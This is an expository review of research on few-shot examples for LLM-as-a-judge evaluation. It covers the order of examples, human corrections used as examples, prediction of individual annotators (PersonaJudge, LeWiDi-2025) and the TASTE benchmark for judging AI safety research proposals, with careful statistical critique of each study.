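The judge then did badly on new material. It compared 60 pairs of stories, each pairing a reasoning model with a counterpart without reasoning training. It chose the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while seven human readers gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. The readers agreed with one another barely more than chance, so no judge could have matched them closely, but that doesn't explain the judge's strong preference for reasoning models. Readers slightly preferred DeepSeek-V3 to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, yet the judge chose R1 in 95% of those pairs.

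The rated stories came from Reddit users and 2023 models and varied widely in quality, while the new pairs came from much stronger models and differed more subtly. Clustering can only spread the examples across the stories in the pool. A judge of current outputs probably needs some of them among its examples, and it certainly needs to be validated on them.

### The order of the examples

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* that reordering the same few examples could drop a model's performance from near the best known results to chance. This happened even with the largest models of the time, and an order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another.

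More recent measurements are less dramatic. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-5 nano, on general tasks such as sorting news and solving mathematics problems. For each task they drew ten sets of examples and put each set in ten different orders. They then calculated two standard deviations:

1. Keep the set and change the order. The accuracy varied by 1.97 percentage points on average.
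2. Keep the order and change the set. The accuracy varied by 2.25 points on average.

Changing the order of the examples mattered nearly as much as replacing all of them. For GPT-5 nano, it mattered slightly more, at 2.3 points compared with 2.0. The tests did not include the largest commercial models, and none of the tasks involved judging. Yoshida's essay scores suggest a similar decline in the effect of order, which was much smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5.

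An average difference of two points can hide much larger differences on individual datasets. In the entropy study, Llama3-8B scored 0.690 on one dataset with median-entropy examples grouped by label, and 0.546 with the same examples shuffled. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco suggest that the smallest models do better with shuffled examples and those with 7 or 8 billion parameters do better with grouped ones. The evidence for such a rule is weak because the study used only two models of each size and one shuffle per dataset.

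Szczęsny and colleagues recommend alternating the classes, starting each round with the most common and ending with the rarest. For Llama-3.1-8B, this order averaged 0.741, compared with 0.726 for balanced examples in random order. But three of their four datasets had equal or nearly equal classes, so "most common first" was close to an arbitrary label order. On the one clearly unbalanced dataset, the emotion tweets, the recommended order beat a random one by at most 0.006. Putting all the optimistic tweets at the end worked better for the optimism class, as recency bias would predict.

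Choosing varied examples may make their order matter less. *Data-Efficient Biomedical In-Context Learning* (2025) tested all six orders of three examples. Results from its diversity-based method varied least across orders on two datasets, but not on another about drug interactions.

Li and colleagues searched for a good order by scoring up to 128 orders on a separate set of labelled items and keeping the best. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order. A typical order may already come close to that. For example, if the best order scores 85% and a typical one 81%, the typical one reaches 95% of the best accuracy. The search needed about 250 labelled items to work reliably, and the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another. Averaging a judge's scores over a few random orders needs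 no extra labels, but it multiplies the number of calls.

### Human corrections as examples

Evaluation software has turned the past-errors method into a routine. LangSmith, a platform from the company LangChain, is a well-known example. Chase (2024), in *Aligning LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Preferences*, describes the loop:

1. The judge scores an output.
2. A user who disagrees changes the score and can add an explanation.
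3. LangSmith stores the item, the corrected score and the explanation.
4. The next time the judge runs, LangSmith inserts stored corrections into its prompt.

According to LangChain's documentation, a judge's prompt includes five corrections by default, and if there are more, the software picks among them at random. The judge's standard can therefore shift as corrections accumulate, even if nobody edits its instructions, which makes scores from different months harder to compare.

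Chase presents the method as a way to bring judges closer to users' preferences, but does not report agreement before and after corrections. LangChain's *How to Calibrate LLM-as-a-Judge* advises users to track agreement over time, so a team can check the effect on its own data.

*ALLURE* (Hasanbeig, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) is the best-documented early test of using a judge's corrected mistakes as examples. GPT-4 marked 504 answers from eight models to navigation puzzles with known solutions. A program flagged the marks that contradicted the solution, a person checked the corrected examples, and these were added to GPT-4's prompt for later marking. In one case, GPT-4 wrongly rejected "1, Left, 2" when the expected answer was "1, 2", but accepted it after seeing a corrected example in which "3, Left, 6" counted as right.

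Performance fell as the number of corrections grew to 30 and improved overall only at 45. Hasanbeig and colleagues also sorted the examples into five groups by kind of error, such as answers that fooled the judge with keywords from the puzzle or with long arguments. GPT-4 made 19 errors with all the groups in the prompt, 62 without the keyword group, and 23 without the long-argument group. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 504 answers exclude those that supplied the examples, so leakage may account for some of the benefit.

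Databricks' *MemAlign* combines corrections with written rules. One model call extracts general guidelines from an expert's comments, and the judge receives all of these along with the five past examples most relevant to the new item. In the company's own tests, with up to 50 training examples per dataset, the judge often exceeded 90% accuracy on items it had already received feedback on, which mostly shows that it can look up a stored answer. On new items, it was better than automatic prompt optimisers (programs that rewrite the judge's instructions) at checking whether answers were correct, and about as good on the other criteria. Removing either the guidelines or the examples lowered performance on the one criterion Databricks examined in detail. Explanations worked slightly better than bare labels when there were five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed after that.

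*Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* also found that written comments helped, although a model wrote them. Storing these critiques of labelled examples and general guidance drawn from them improved accuracy by an average of 8.1 points over zero-shot prompting and 4.6 points over a retrieval-based baseline.

None of these experiments compares corrections with an equal number of ordinary labelled items from the same person. The difference could matter because corrections leave out the verdicts the judge already got right, and they may lean heavily towards one answer. If a user corrected every error the video judge made on NExT-QA with the accept-heavy set, for instance, 90% of the new examples would have the verdict No. Those examples might make the judge stricter about everything, including answers it had been right to accept. A fair test would give one judge the corrections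 and another a random sample of the same user's verdicts, then score both on items the user marked later.

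## Experiments that change which annotator the examples come from

Collecting a particular person's verdicts is worthwhile only if a judge learns something from them that it would not learn from another person's. To test this, an experimenter can replace the target annotator's demonstrations with someone else's while keeping the model and test items fixed. The PersonaJudge study (He et al., July 2026) included this control and offers the most direct evidence on the question.

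### The verdicts and the two-step prompt

The study's 32 annotators were professionals from an in-house team. They compared pairs of chatbot replies and chose the more helpful one or, in a separate task, the more harmless one. They could also answer "neutral". Each task had 21 annotators, and ten people did both tasks. Annotators gave 100 verdicts for each task they did, for a total of 4,200.

The researchers also used software to log clicks, scrolling and pauses while the annotators worked. Afterwards, the annotators watched a replay of their own session and explained their decisions aloud, which produced rationales. A verdict took just under a minute on average, and the explanation took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes.

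The demonstrations contained verdicts alone, verdicts with the activity log, verdicts with rationales, or verdicts with both. He et al. tested each kind with 1, 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier, for a total of 64 set-ups. All four models are much less capable than those available in late 2026.

The judge reached each verdict in two steps:

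1. It received k of the annotator's past verdicts, half of them neutral and half expressing a preference, and predicted whether the annotator would have a preference on the new pair. If not, the verdict was neutral.
2. Otherwise it received k past verdicts in which the annotator had preferred a reply, half for A and half for B, and predicted which reply the annotator would prefer.

Suppose Cleo calls seven pairs in ten neutral and Ana calls one in ten neutral. With four demonstrations split evenly, the first prompt contains two neutral verdicts whichever annotator they come from. If Cleo's examples predict her verdicts better than Ana's examples do, label balance can't be the reason. But the even split also hides how often each person chooses neutral, which is one of the most useful things to know about them. An even split is impossible with only one demonstration.

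### Replacing the target annotator's examples

Three annotators judged each pair of replies, so the researchers could run the control without any new calls to the models. To see how well Ben's examples predict Ana, for instance, they would take the verdict that the judge predicted for Ben on a pair both people had judged, and score it against Ana's verdict. They averaged over all the other annotators available for the pair. The test covers the 84.1% of verdicts for which such a prediction existed, with these accuracies:

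| Task and source of the examples | One example | Two | Four | Eight | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, the annotator's own | 0.443 | 0.471 | 0.496 | 0.501 | 0.477 |
| Harmlessness, another person's | 0.445 | 0.447 | 0.454 | 0.460 | 0.450 |
| Helpfulness, the annotator's own | 0.496 | 0.516 | 0.522 | 0.525 | 0.515 |
| Helpfulness, another person's | 0.456 | 0.473 | 0.474 | 0.483 | 0.471 |

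The annotator's own examples worked better for 15 of the 21 annotators on harmlessness and 20 of the 21 on helpfulness. Both overall differences were statistically significant (p = 0.019 and p < 0.001). This is good evidence that a person's examples convey something specific to that person, although the effect is small.

He and colleagues write that the advantage is negligible with one example and grows with more, which they take as a sign of genuine personalization. This pattern holds only for harmlessness. On helpfulness, the advantage was already 4.0 points with one example and stayed between 4.2 and 4.8 points with more. One verdict can hardly convey an annotator's criteria for a helpful reply, so part of the advantage probably comes from something else.

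A little of it may come from how the researchers handled two annotators who rarely chose neutral on helpfulness. They skipped the first step for these two, so the judge could never wrongly predict neutral when given the annotators' own examples, but it could when given other people's. Since the judges chose neutral for only about one pair in eight, this would add less than a point to the average. The label on a single example may also have reflected how often the annotator chose neutral.

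It is less clear whether another person's examples are better than none. On all items, zero-shot judges averaged 0.452 on harmlessness and 0.496 on helpfulness, while judges with the annotator's own examples averaged 0.480 and 0.510. The paper gives no zero-shot score for the items in the swap test, so the control's 0.450 and 0.471 can't be fairly compared with zero-shot judging. He and colleagues' figures don't show that a different person's examples help at all, although they describe such examples in a conference poster as helping "far less".

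The gain over zero-shot also varied widely between annotators. On harmlessness, demonstrations raised average accuracy for 10 annotators and lowered it for 11. Two annotators account for the entire average gain. Demonstrations raised the judges' agreement with one of them from 12% of pairs to 53%, and with the other from 21% to 45%. Both people probably chose neutral most of the time, while zero-shot judges chose it for only 1% to 2% of pairs. Much of the improvement may therefore come from getting the judge to use the neutral option at all, which anyone's examples could do.

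### Rationales, activity logs and the number of examples

The kind of demonstration mattered more than the choice of model. Each figure below averages over the factors not named in its row:

| Demonstrations | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 0.452 | 0.496 |
| Verdicts only | 0.489 | 0.501 |
| Verdicts and activity log | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Verdicts and rationales | 0.505 | 0.537 |
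| Verdicts, rationales and activity log | 0.469 | 0.510 |
| One | 0.444 | 0.491 |
| Two | 0.472 | 0.511 |
| Four | 0.500 | 0.519 |
| Eight | 0.503 | 0.519 |

Rationales helped most, though their advantage over bare verdicts was significant only on helpfulness. Adding the activity log lowered accuracy on both tasks, with or without rationales. The judge received the log as raw events with coordinates and timestamps, and He and colleagues suggest that a summary, such as how often someone reread a reply, might work better. Accuracy levelled off at four demonstrations, and a single demonstration was slightly worse than none.

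The recommended set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and rationales, raised accuracy from 0.482 to 0.581 on harmlessness and from 0.500 to 0.558 on helpfulness. But the researchers picked it from 64 set-ups and tested each with a single draw of demonstrations per annotator. After they corrected for multiple tests, only three set-ups on harmlessness and none on helpfulness still differed significantly from zero-shot.

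### Simpler predictors and departures from consensus

A count of someone's past verdicts is enough for a much cheaper method, which is to predict that person's most frequent verdict every time. On average, PersonaJudge scored 1.9 points below this method on harmlessness and 4.2 points above it on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant (p = 0.95 and p = 0.14). He and colleagues also compared several predictors on the items that had a majority verdict:

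| Predictor | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three annotators | 0.798 | 0.767 |
| PersonaJudge | 0.490 | 0.527 |
| The person's most frequent verdict | 0.502 | 0.464 |
| The task's most frequent verdict | 0.451 | 0.343 |

(The majority includes the annotator's own verdict, and nobody would have it for a new item.)

This is a serious limit, but it is partly due to the study's design, because balanced demonstrations could not show the judge how common neutral verdicts were. On harmlessness, people chose neutral for 43.9% of pairs. Judges given demonstrations chose it for 10% to 20%, according to the paper's breakdown by model, although its table of errors implies about 27%. The prompt could have stated the frequency in words ("this person chose neutral on 44 of 100 pairs") and used the examples to convey the criteria, but the study didn't test this.

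In the other main result, PersonaJudge recovered some of the verdicts on which an annotator departed from the consensus, 36.7% on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. He and colleagues conclude that any success on these verdicts must come from information about the individual, because predicting the consensus would always fail. But a judge that guessed at random among the three verdicts would recover 33.3%.

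Two other measures are more encouraging. The judge disagreed with the consensus more often when the annotator did, by 11.7 and 14.7 percentage points. When both disagreed with it, they gave the same verdict 61.7% and 63.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, ambiguous items could lead both people and judges to disagree with the consensus, regardless of the examples. The paper would need to report the same measures for the swapped examples to rule this out.

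### Predicting individual annotators in a shared task

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted how particular annotators had labelled four datasets. The annotators judged whether replies were ironic, how sarcastic replies were (1 to 6), how closely two questions paraphrased each other (−5 to 5), and whether one sentence followed from another. The irony and sarcasm datasets each had hundreds of annotators, and the other two had four each.

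The DeMeVa team (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), which came second, used only prompting for this task. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, they gave each model ten examples of the target annotator's past labels. They chose the examples either for similarity to the new item, with a penalty for near-duplicates, or in proportion to how often the annotator used each label. The second method preserves these frequencies, which PersonaJudge's balanced prompts hid.

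Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe the winning system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model on more than 40 datasets in which people's answers vary or are uncertain, and then on each competition dataset. The model's prompts contained an average of 16 to 35 examples from the target annotator. They also tested it with only one example and without the annotators' demographic details.

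The table shows the error in predicting individuals (lower is better). For irony and inference, the error is the share of wrong labels. For the two scales, it is the average distance from the true rating, divided by the scale's range.

| Method | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label in the dataset | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| DeMeVa, GPT-4o, similar examples | 0.294 | 0.175 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
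| DeMeVa, GPT-4o, proportional examples | 0.300 | 0.172 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Opt-ICL | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Opt-ICL, one example | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| Opt-ICL, no demographics | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |

More examples from the annotator clearly helped Opt-ICL, while demographic details made almost no difference. On paraphrases, the examples helped even though the model had seen the annotator's labels in training and the prompt already named the annotator.

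The models in the DeMeVa system also reproduced individual annotators' habits. One paraphrase annotator gave a 0 to most pairs without a contradiction, even unrelated ones that colleagues marked as negative. The models tended to do the same for that annotator, and they never predicted 0 for two colleagues who rarely used it. But they often predicted unanimous agreement on items that looked straightforward, even though the annotators had disagreed on them.

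Neither team swapped annotators, so some of the benefit could come from general information about how people use the scale. Their baseline was also easier to beat than PersonaJudge's, because it used the most frequent label in the whole dataset instead of each annotator's most frequent label. Even so, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B did worse than this baseline on irony. On the two datasets with four annotators, a small model trained on text-annotator pairs beat both teams, with errors of 0.080 and 0.124.

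### Examples from a person or a description of that person

A profile that a model writes from a person's past verdicts is a more informative description than their demographic details. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared both with examples on ratings of opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. They trained a model to predict ratings and measured how much each kind of information reduced its loss compared with having none. Examples were the most informative, and the best profiles preserved over 70% of the information in them. Demographics added little except in a survey of US political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive.

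Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found profiles much less useful. They used the shared task's inference and paraphrase data, and had the models predict both an annotator's label and the explanation for it. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small model, was:

| Information about the annotator | Inference | Paraphrase (exact score) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier only | 47.2% | 29.2% |
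| Written profile | 49.2% | 27.8% |
| 50 examples | 53.5% | 40.7% |
| Profile and 50 examples | 54.5% | 41.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the annotator's labels | 63.8% | 45.0% |

The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. Sorensen and colleagues trained their model to use profiles, and a person's values clearly affect moral judgments but have little bearing on whether two questions mean the same thing. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller for larger models, so the advantage of fine-tuning may not hold for a strong judge.

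Demographic descriptions can also make simulated annotators more alike than real ones. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) had Llama2-13B label tweets about Brexit as six annotators, given a demographic description of each. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.58 to 0.81 among the simulated annotators, depending on how much randomness the model's settings allowed, but only 0.35 among the real ones. On a second dataset, six of eight personas matched no human annotator. Llama2 is an old model, but the result shows why agreement among simulated annotators is weak evidence of how closely they resemble real people.

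A profile still has practical advantages, because the annotator can read and correct it and it takes up less of the prompt than 50 examples. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) presents a method for personalised judges that uses both, writing a persona from a user's past choices and adding selected examples.

### Which annotators a model can predict

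In PersonaJudge, the judges tended to predict annotators less accurately the more those annotators disagreed with their colleagues (r = −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness). Accuracy was also lower for annotators who often chose neutral, strongly so on helpfulness (r = −0.89) and weakly on harmlessness (r = −0.27), partly because the judges seldom chose neutral themselves.

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, October 2026) tested the pattern on a much larger scale, running 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. None of the algorithms was a prompted language model, because these were expensive and no more accurate in preliminary trials. Each standard deviation increase in an annotator's disagreement with the others raised the normalized squared error by 0.025, or about 2.5 more errors per 100 items for simple yes/no predictions.

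The number of labels a person had given made no significant difference. The result doesn't contradict the gains from extra demonstrations in PersonaJudge, because this study compared different people instead of giving the algorithms more labels from the same person.

These findings complicate a method that treats predictability as a sign of good work. *ARTICLE* (Dutta, Pandita and colleagues, 2025) put ten of an annotator's labels in the prompt of a small model, Mistral-7B, and had it predict that person's other labels. If the predictions had a low F1 score, the annotator was counted as inconsistent. The aim was to remove careless annotators but keep those who consistently hold unusual views, whom a comparison with the majority would penalise.

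The researchers removed annotators whose labels Mistral predicted with an F1 below 0.45, then used Mistral to predict the majority labels of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Its F1 was higher than after filtering with an established measure of annotator quality, for example 0.696 against 0.669 for Democrats on one dataset. But the test is partly circular, since removing people whose labels Mistral predicts poorly should also make the group's majority labels easier for it to predict. The individual scores must also be noisy, because each annotator in that dataset labelled about 20 comments, which leaves ten for testing.

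Other models flagged many of the same annotators, so the scores are not just noise, but it is less certain what they measure. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks a robust way to tell justified disagreement from inconsistency. If dissenters are generally harder to predict, the filter will tend to remove some of the people it was designed to protect.

### What an annotator's examples can convey

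A gain from someone's own examples can have several causes, and they call for different remedies. In Cleo's case they might look like this:

| What the examples convey | In Cleo's verdicts | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | She rejects four summaries in six, while Ana rejects three. | State her rejection rate in the prompt, or move the judge's cut-off to match it, and see whether her examples still help. |
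| Use of neutral | She calls close pairs neutral where Ana picks a winner. | Score the neutral decision separately from the choice of winner. |
| Criteria | She rejects any summary that leaves out a date. | Keep the label balance equal and swap the annotator. |
| Errors | She once pressed ACCEPT by mistake. | Ask her to judge the same items again weeks later. |

An annotator's severity and use of "neutral" are the easiest traits to learn, because much of both can be seen in how often the annotator chooses each label. Both also seem to be real habits. The ten people who did both PersonaJudge tasks used "neutral" at similar rates in each (r = 0.73), although ten is a small sample. In the inference data that Chen and colleagues studied, one annotator chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often.

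It is harder to show that examples convey an annotator's criteria. The swap test is the best evidence because its prompts balanced the labels. The benefit of rationales also suggests this, but explanations gave mixed results in the DeMeVa experiments. With proportional examples, explanations reduced GPT-4o's error on inference from 0.25 to 0.23 but raised Llama's from 0.22 to 0.25.

It may also take more than four examples to reveal an annotator's criteria. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of four annotators had written an explanation and chosen its label. It was right 57% of the time when given one annotation and 96% when given the average of 50. A judge doesn't average its examples this way, but an annotator's habits can evidently be easier to detect across dozens of verdicts than in one.

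A judge that learns from a person's labels can also learn that person's errors. Dutta and colleagues flagged one annotator who had marked "Can't wait to see you guys" as offensive and a lewd joke as inoffensive. A judge that copies from similar examples could repeat such an error, and a rationale might expose it. The project that produced the shared task's inference dataset addressed this problem directly by having annotators explain their labels and later judge whether each label and explanation was valid.

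Choosing reliable annotators in advance may not work. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that neither demographics nor psychological traits predicted how inconsistent an annotator would be, and that inconsistency depended on the topic as well as the annotator. Having annotators judge the same items twice is a better check. He and colleagues did not do this for PersonaJudge, so nobody knows how accurately its annotators' first judgments would have predicted their second.

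### Consensus examples or individual ones

The strongest reason to use consensus labels is that they reduce accidental errors. If three annotators share a standard and each independently mislabels 10% of items, their majority is wrong on only 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Consensus examples also work for people who have never labelled anything. In PersonaJudge, the majority verdict on harmlessness matched individuals about 80% of the time, compared with 49% for the judge, so a judge that predicted the majority better could also predict most individuals better.

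But the calculation depends on the annotators sharing a standard. When they don't, voting removes real differences between them as well as mistakes. The losses fall mainly on the annotators who dissent most, whose labels existing methods already predict least accurately. The majority's verdicts may not be coherent either, since Ana and Ben can outvote Cleo on one item and Ben and Cleo can outvote Ana on the next.

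Examples from individual annotators keep those differences. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reviews earlier research in which modelling each annotator's labels directly performed better than pooling them by majority vote. Predictions for individuals can also be combined afterwards, whereas one annotator's label can't be recovered from a consensus label. Opt-ICL and DeMeVa estimated the distribution of a group's labels by predicting each member's labels separately, and they finished first and second on that task too.

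The main objection to using a person's own examples is that they have so far helped little for the effort they take. PersonaJudge's advantage over using another person's examples was three to four points, and it did not reliably beat a simple count of each person's past verdicts. Rationales helped, but an annotator would need more than three hours to write 40 of them. Using examples to imitate an identifiable person also requires that person's consent.

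Which annotator's labels to use in the examples depends on whose verdict the judge is meant to predict. Consensus examples are wrong for predicting what one particular expert would say, even when the labels contain little noise. They are a reasonable default for filtering outputs for a broad public, provided that the team separately checks accuracy for annotators who often dissent.

Grouping similar annotators is a compromise between the two. Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into groups that shared a value profile. Two groups preserved 60% of the usable information about individuals on toxicity ratings and 51% on US political opinions. On both, eight groups did about as well as a separate profile for each person. Grouping preserved much less on hate speech and moral judgments.

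## A test with expert graders: AI safety researchers' verdicts as examples

In the TASTE benchmark, models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Each label records a single expert's verdict, but Baig and colleagues selected the pairs so that other experts would mostly agree with it. They also tested whether a model chooses better when its prompt includes the experts' past verdicts.

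### From ratings to labels

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety evaluated them, four to a question:

1. Each researcher read the three proposals alone, ranked them, scored each from 1 to 5 and stated a confidence of weak, medium or strong.
2. The four researchers split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and then revised their own scores.
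3. Baig and colleagues looked for proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after the discussion. That researcher's preference became the label.
4. They allowed each proposal to appear in at most ten pairs, which reduced the set from 166 pairs to 92.

The two proposals in a pair can answer different questions, and in 74 of the 92 pairs they do.

The estimate of 77% human agreement comes from the two researchers who had not discussed the question with the person behind the label. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues picked one of those two researchers' scores at random, then checked whether the proposal favoured by the label had the higher score. The scores differed in 85 pairs and tied in the other seven. The figure depends somewhat on the method. Baig and colleagues got 83% when they counted only pairs where one other researcher had scored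 both proposals, but just 50 pairs qualified. They got between 70% and 82% when they removed surplus pairs at random instead of by a fixed rule.

The selection of pairs also raised the 77% figure a great deal, and experts would probably agree much less often on a random pair of proposals. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on only 53% of preferences between proposals for the same question, across all levels of confidence.

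### What the examples contained

The prompts with examples covered 30 questions, none of which had produced the proposals being tested. For each question, the model saw the full text of all three proposals and every evaluation that a researcher had made with medium or strong confidence. An evaluation looked roughly like this (the content is invented):

```
R1 - UPDATED (post-discussion):
Scores (overall / high-level / approach):
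A: 3 / 3 / 2
B: 2 / 2 / 2
C: 4 / 4 / 3
Ranking: C > A > B
Confidence: strong
Comment on B: Mostly repeats published work.
```

"R1" is an anonymous code for one researcher. "High-level" refers to the research direction and "approach" to the method. Evaluations from before and after the discussion appeared separately, so a prompt could contain up to 240 evaluations. The 90 proposals alone total about 25,000 words. This is many-shot prompting, with comments serving as rationales.

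The model was instructed to predict a particular researcher's verdict, such as R1's, and to set aside its own taste. If the questions were divided evenly, R1 would have evaluated about 12 of the 30 in the examples. The rest showed other people's verdicts.

Many of the verdicts used as examples were a poor guide to any shared standard. Strong-confidence verdicts given after discussion agreed with other researchers' verdicts 68% of the time. Medium-confidence verdicts agreed only 49% of the time before discussion and 42% after it, which is no better than chance, and they outnumbered strong-confidence verdicts in those comparisons by more than two to one. The test labels all came from strong-confidence verdicts given after discussion, but most of the examples probably did not, so TASTE can't show how well carefully filtered examples would work.

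### Results with and without the rubric

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models in four conditions. The rubric was the guidance the researchers themselves had received, including a description of each score. The table gives accuracy for the five models that the paper highlights, and the average for all 19:

| Model | Zero-shot | Rubric only | Examples only | Examples and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
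| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Average of 19 models | 47% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

Adding examples to the rubric raised Kimi K3's accuracy by seven points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by six, left Fable 5's about the same, and lowered Opus 5's by ten. Of the 19 models, 12 improved, six got worse and one stayed the same, and the average gain was about three points. GPT-5.6 Terra gained the most, rising from 48% to 60%.

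According to the paper's summary, examples help some models but not others. That fairly describes their effect when added to the rubric, but they helped more without it. Without the rubric, examples improved 17 of the 19 models, by an average of 6.5 points, and only Opus 5 did worse. The rubric alone added 4.5 points to the zero-shot average, and the two together added about eight, less than the sum of their separate gains. The examples and the rubric therefore seem to have conveyed some of the same information.

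Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance when given only the rubric, even though Baig and colleagues place both among the most capable models on general tests of AI agents.

### How much 92 pairs can show

If a model's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n independent pairs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 92, the standard error is 0.052, so a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Fable 5's 60% with the rubric is at the edge of that range. Kimi K3's 66% is well outside it, but it is the highest of 76 results (19 models in four conditions), so it is probably partly due to luck.

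A difference between two conditions is harder to assess. If each condition had used a separate set of 92 pairs, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points, larger than any change from adding examples to the rubric. Both conditions used the same pairs, which can make the comparison more precise. The gain in precision depends on how many verdicts changed between conditions, because only those provide evidence of a difference.

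Opus 5 got about nine fewer pairs right with examples. That drop would be significant at the 5% level in a sign test only if no more than 17 verdicts had changed, for example 13 from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Kimi K3's gain of about seven pairs would be significant only if no more than nine verdicts had changed, and GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of about six only if every changed verdict was an improvement. The paper doesn't give the number of changed verdicts, but a model that is close to guessing could easily exceed these limits when its prompt grows by tens of thousands of words. So it is uncertain whether examples helped Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol or harmed Opus 5, and Fable 5's one-point drop is too small to show an effect.

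The pairs are not independent either, which makes the real uncertainty larger. They contain only 50 proposals, and four appear in ten pairs each. If a model judged one of these four differently, its accuracy could rise or fall by up to 11 points, more than Opus 5's decline. With the rubric and no examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56% on all the pairs but 40% on the 52 that contain none of the four. Baig and colleagues do not report how examples affected accuracy on those 52 pairs.

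The improvement over zero-shot prompting in 17 of 19 models is harder to attribute to chance. But the models all judged the same pairs and drew on the same pool of examples, so chance results on a few proposals could have raised many of their scores together.

### What the models wrote about the reviewers

Each model had to write a paragraph of about 100 words before giving its probability that the first proposal would win. Baig and colleagues read these paragraphs and found that models given examples often relied on simple heuristics, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

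In the paragraph reproduced in the paper, the model describes R1 as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3". It writes that R1 marks down ideas that depend heavily on synthetic data and rarely gives a 4, reserving it for concrete security measurements and certain kinds of training work. It then notes that R1 had given a 2 to a proposal similar to the first one, and leans towards the second.

Several effects from earlier sections appear here. The remark about clustering at 3 concerns R1's severity. Severity can't help in choosing between two proposals that R1 scored, since a severe reviewer marks both down. The dislike of synthetic data is a guess at R1's criteria. The appeal to a similar proposal resembles copying from the nearest example.

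Baig and colleagues regard such reasoning as flawed and possibly a sign that the model has overfitted to accidental features of the examples, so they chose the rubric-only prompt for the official benchmark. They offer little evidence for this view. They don't report how often the heuristics appeared, how accurate predictions were with and without them, or whether the prediction about R1 was correct. The model's written justification may also differ from what determined its answer.

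Another fault was that the models often judged a proposal by how well it answered the question, although the rubric told reviewers to judge its content. On pairs written for the same question, a classifier labeled 42% of the models' justifications as resting mainly on fit to the question. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of the five highlighted models on these pairs by 17 points. There are only 18 such pairs, so the gain is about three pairs per model, but it suggests that removing a distraction from the prompt can help as much as adding examples.

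### Predicting a reviewer or judging a proposal

The prompt asked the models to predict R1's verdicts, so R1's habits were relevant evidence. If R1 really does prefer security measurements to work on synthetic data, using that preference should make the predictions more accurate. The criticism is stronger if the aim is to find out which proposal is better, because a judge that has learned R1's favourite techniques could rate a weak proposal highly for using one of them.

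These two aims are hard to separate because the labels came unevenly from the researchers. R1 supplied 38 of the 92 labels, R3 supplied 27 and R2 supplied 14. Three others supplied the remaining 13, and four of the ten researchers supplied none. A judge that predicted R1 perfectly and guessed on the other 54 pairs would be expected to get 38 + 54/2 = 65 right, or 71%, which is higher than any model scored.

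The model cannot use a reviewer's code without examples. With the rubric alone, the 19 models averaged 52% both when predicting a researcher's verdict and when giving their own. Opus 5 scored 62% when giving its own verdict, 51% when predicting a researcher's, and 41% when predicting with examples. Trying to imitate someone may have made it give less weight to the proposals' merits, though chance could also account for much of this pattern.

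A model could in principle learn some of the reasons the researchers disagree. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. These are fairly stable traits, so a person's past verdicts could help predict them. But in 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and examples can't teach a model to predict such misreadings.

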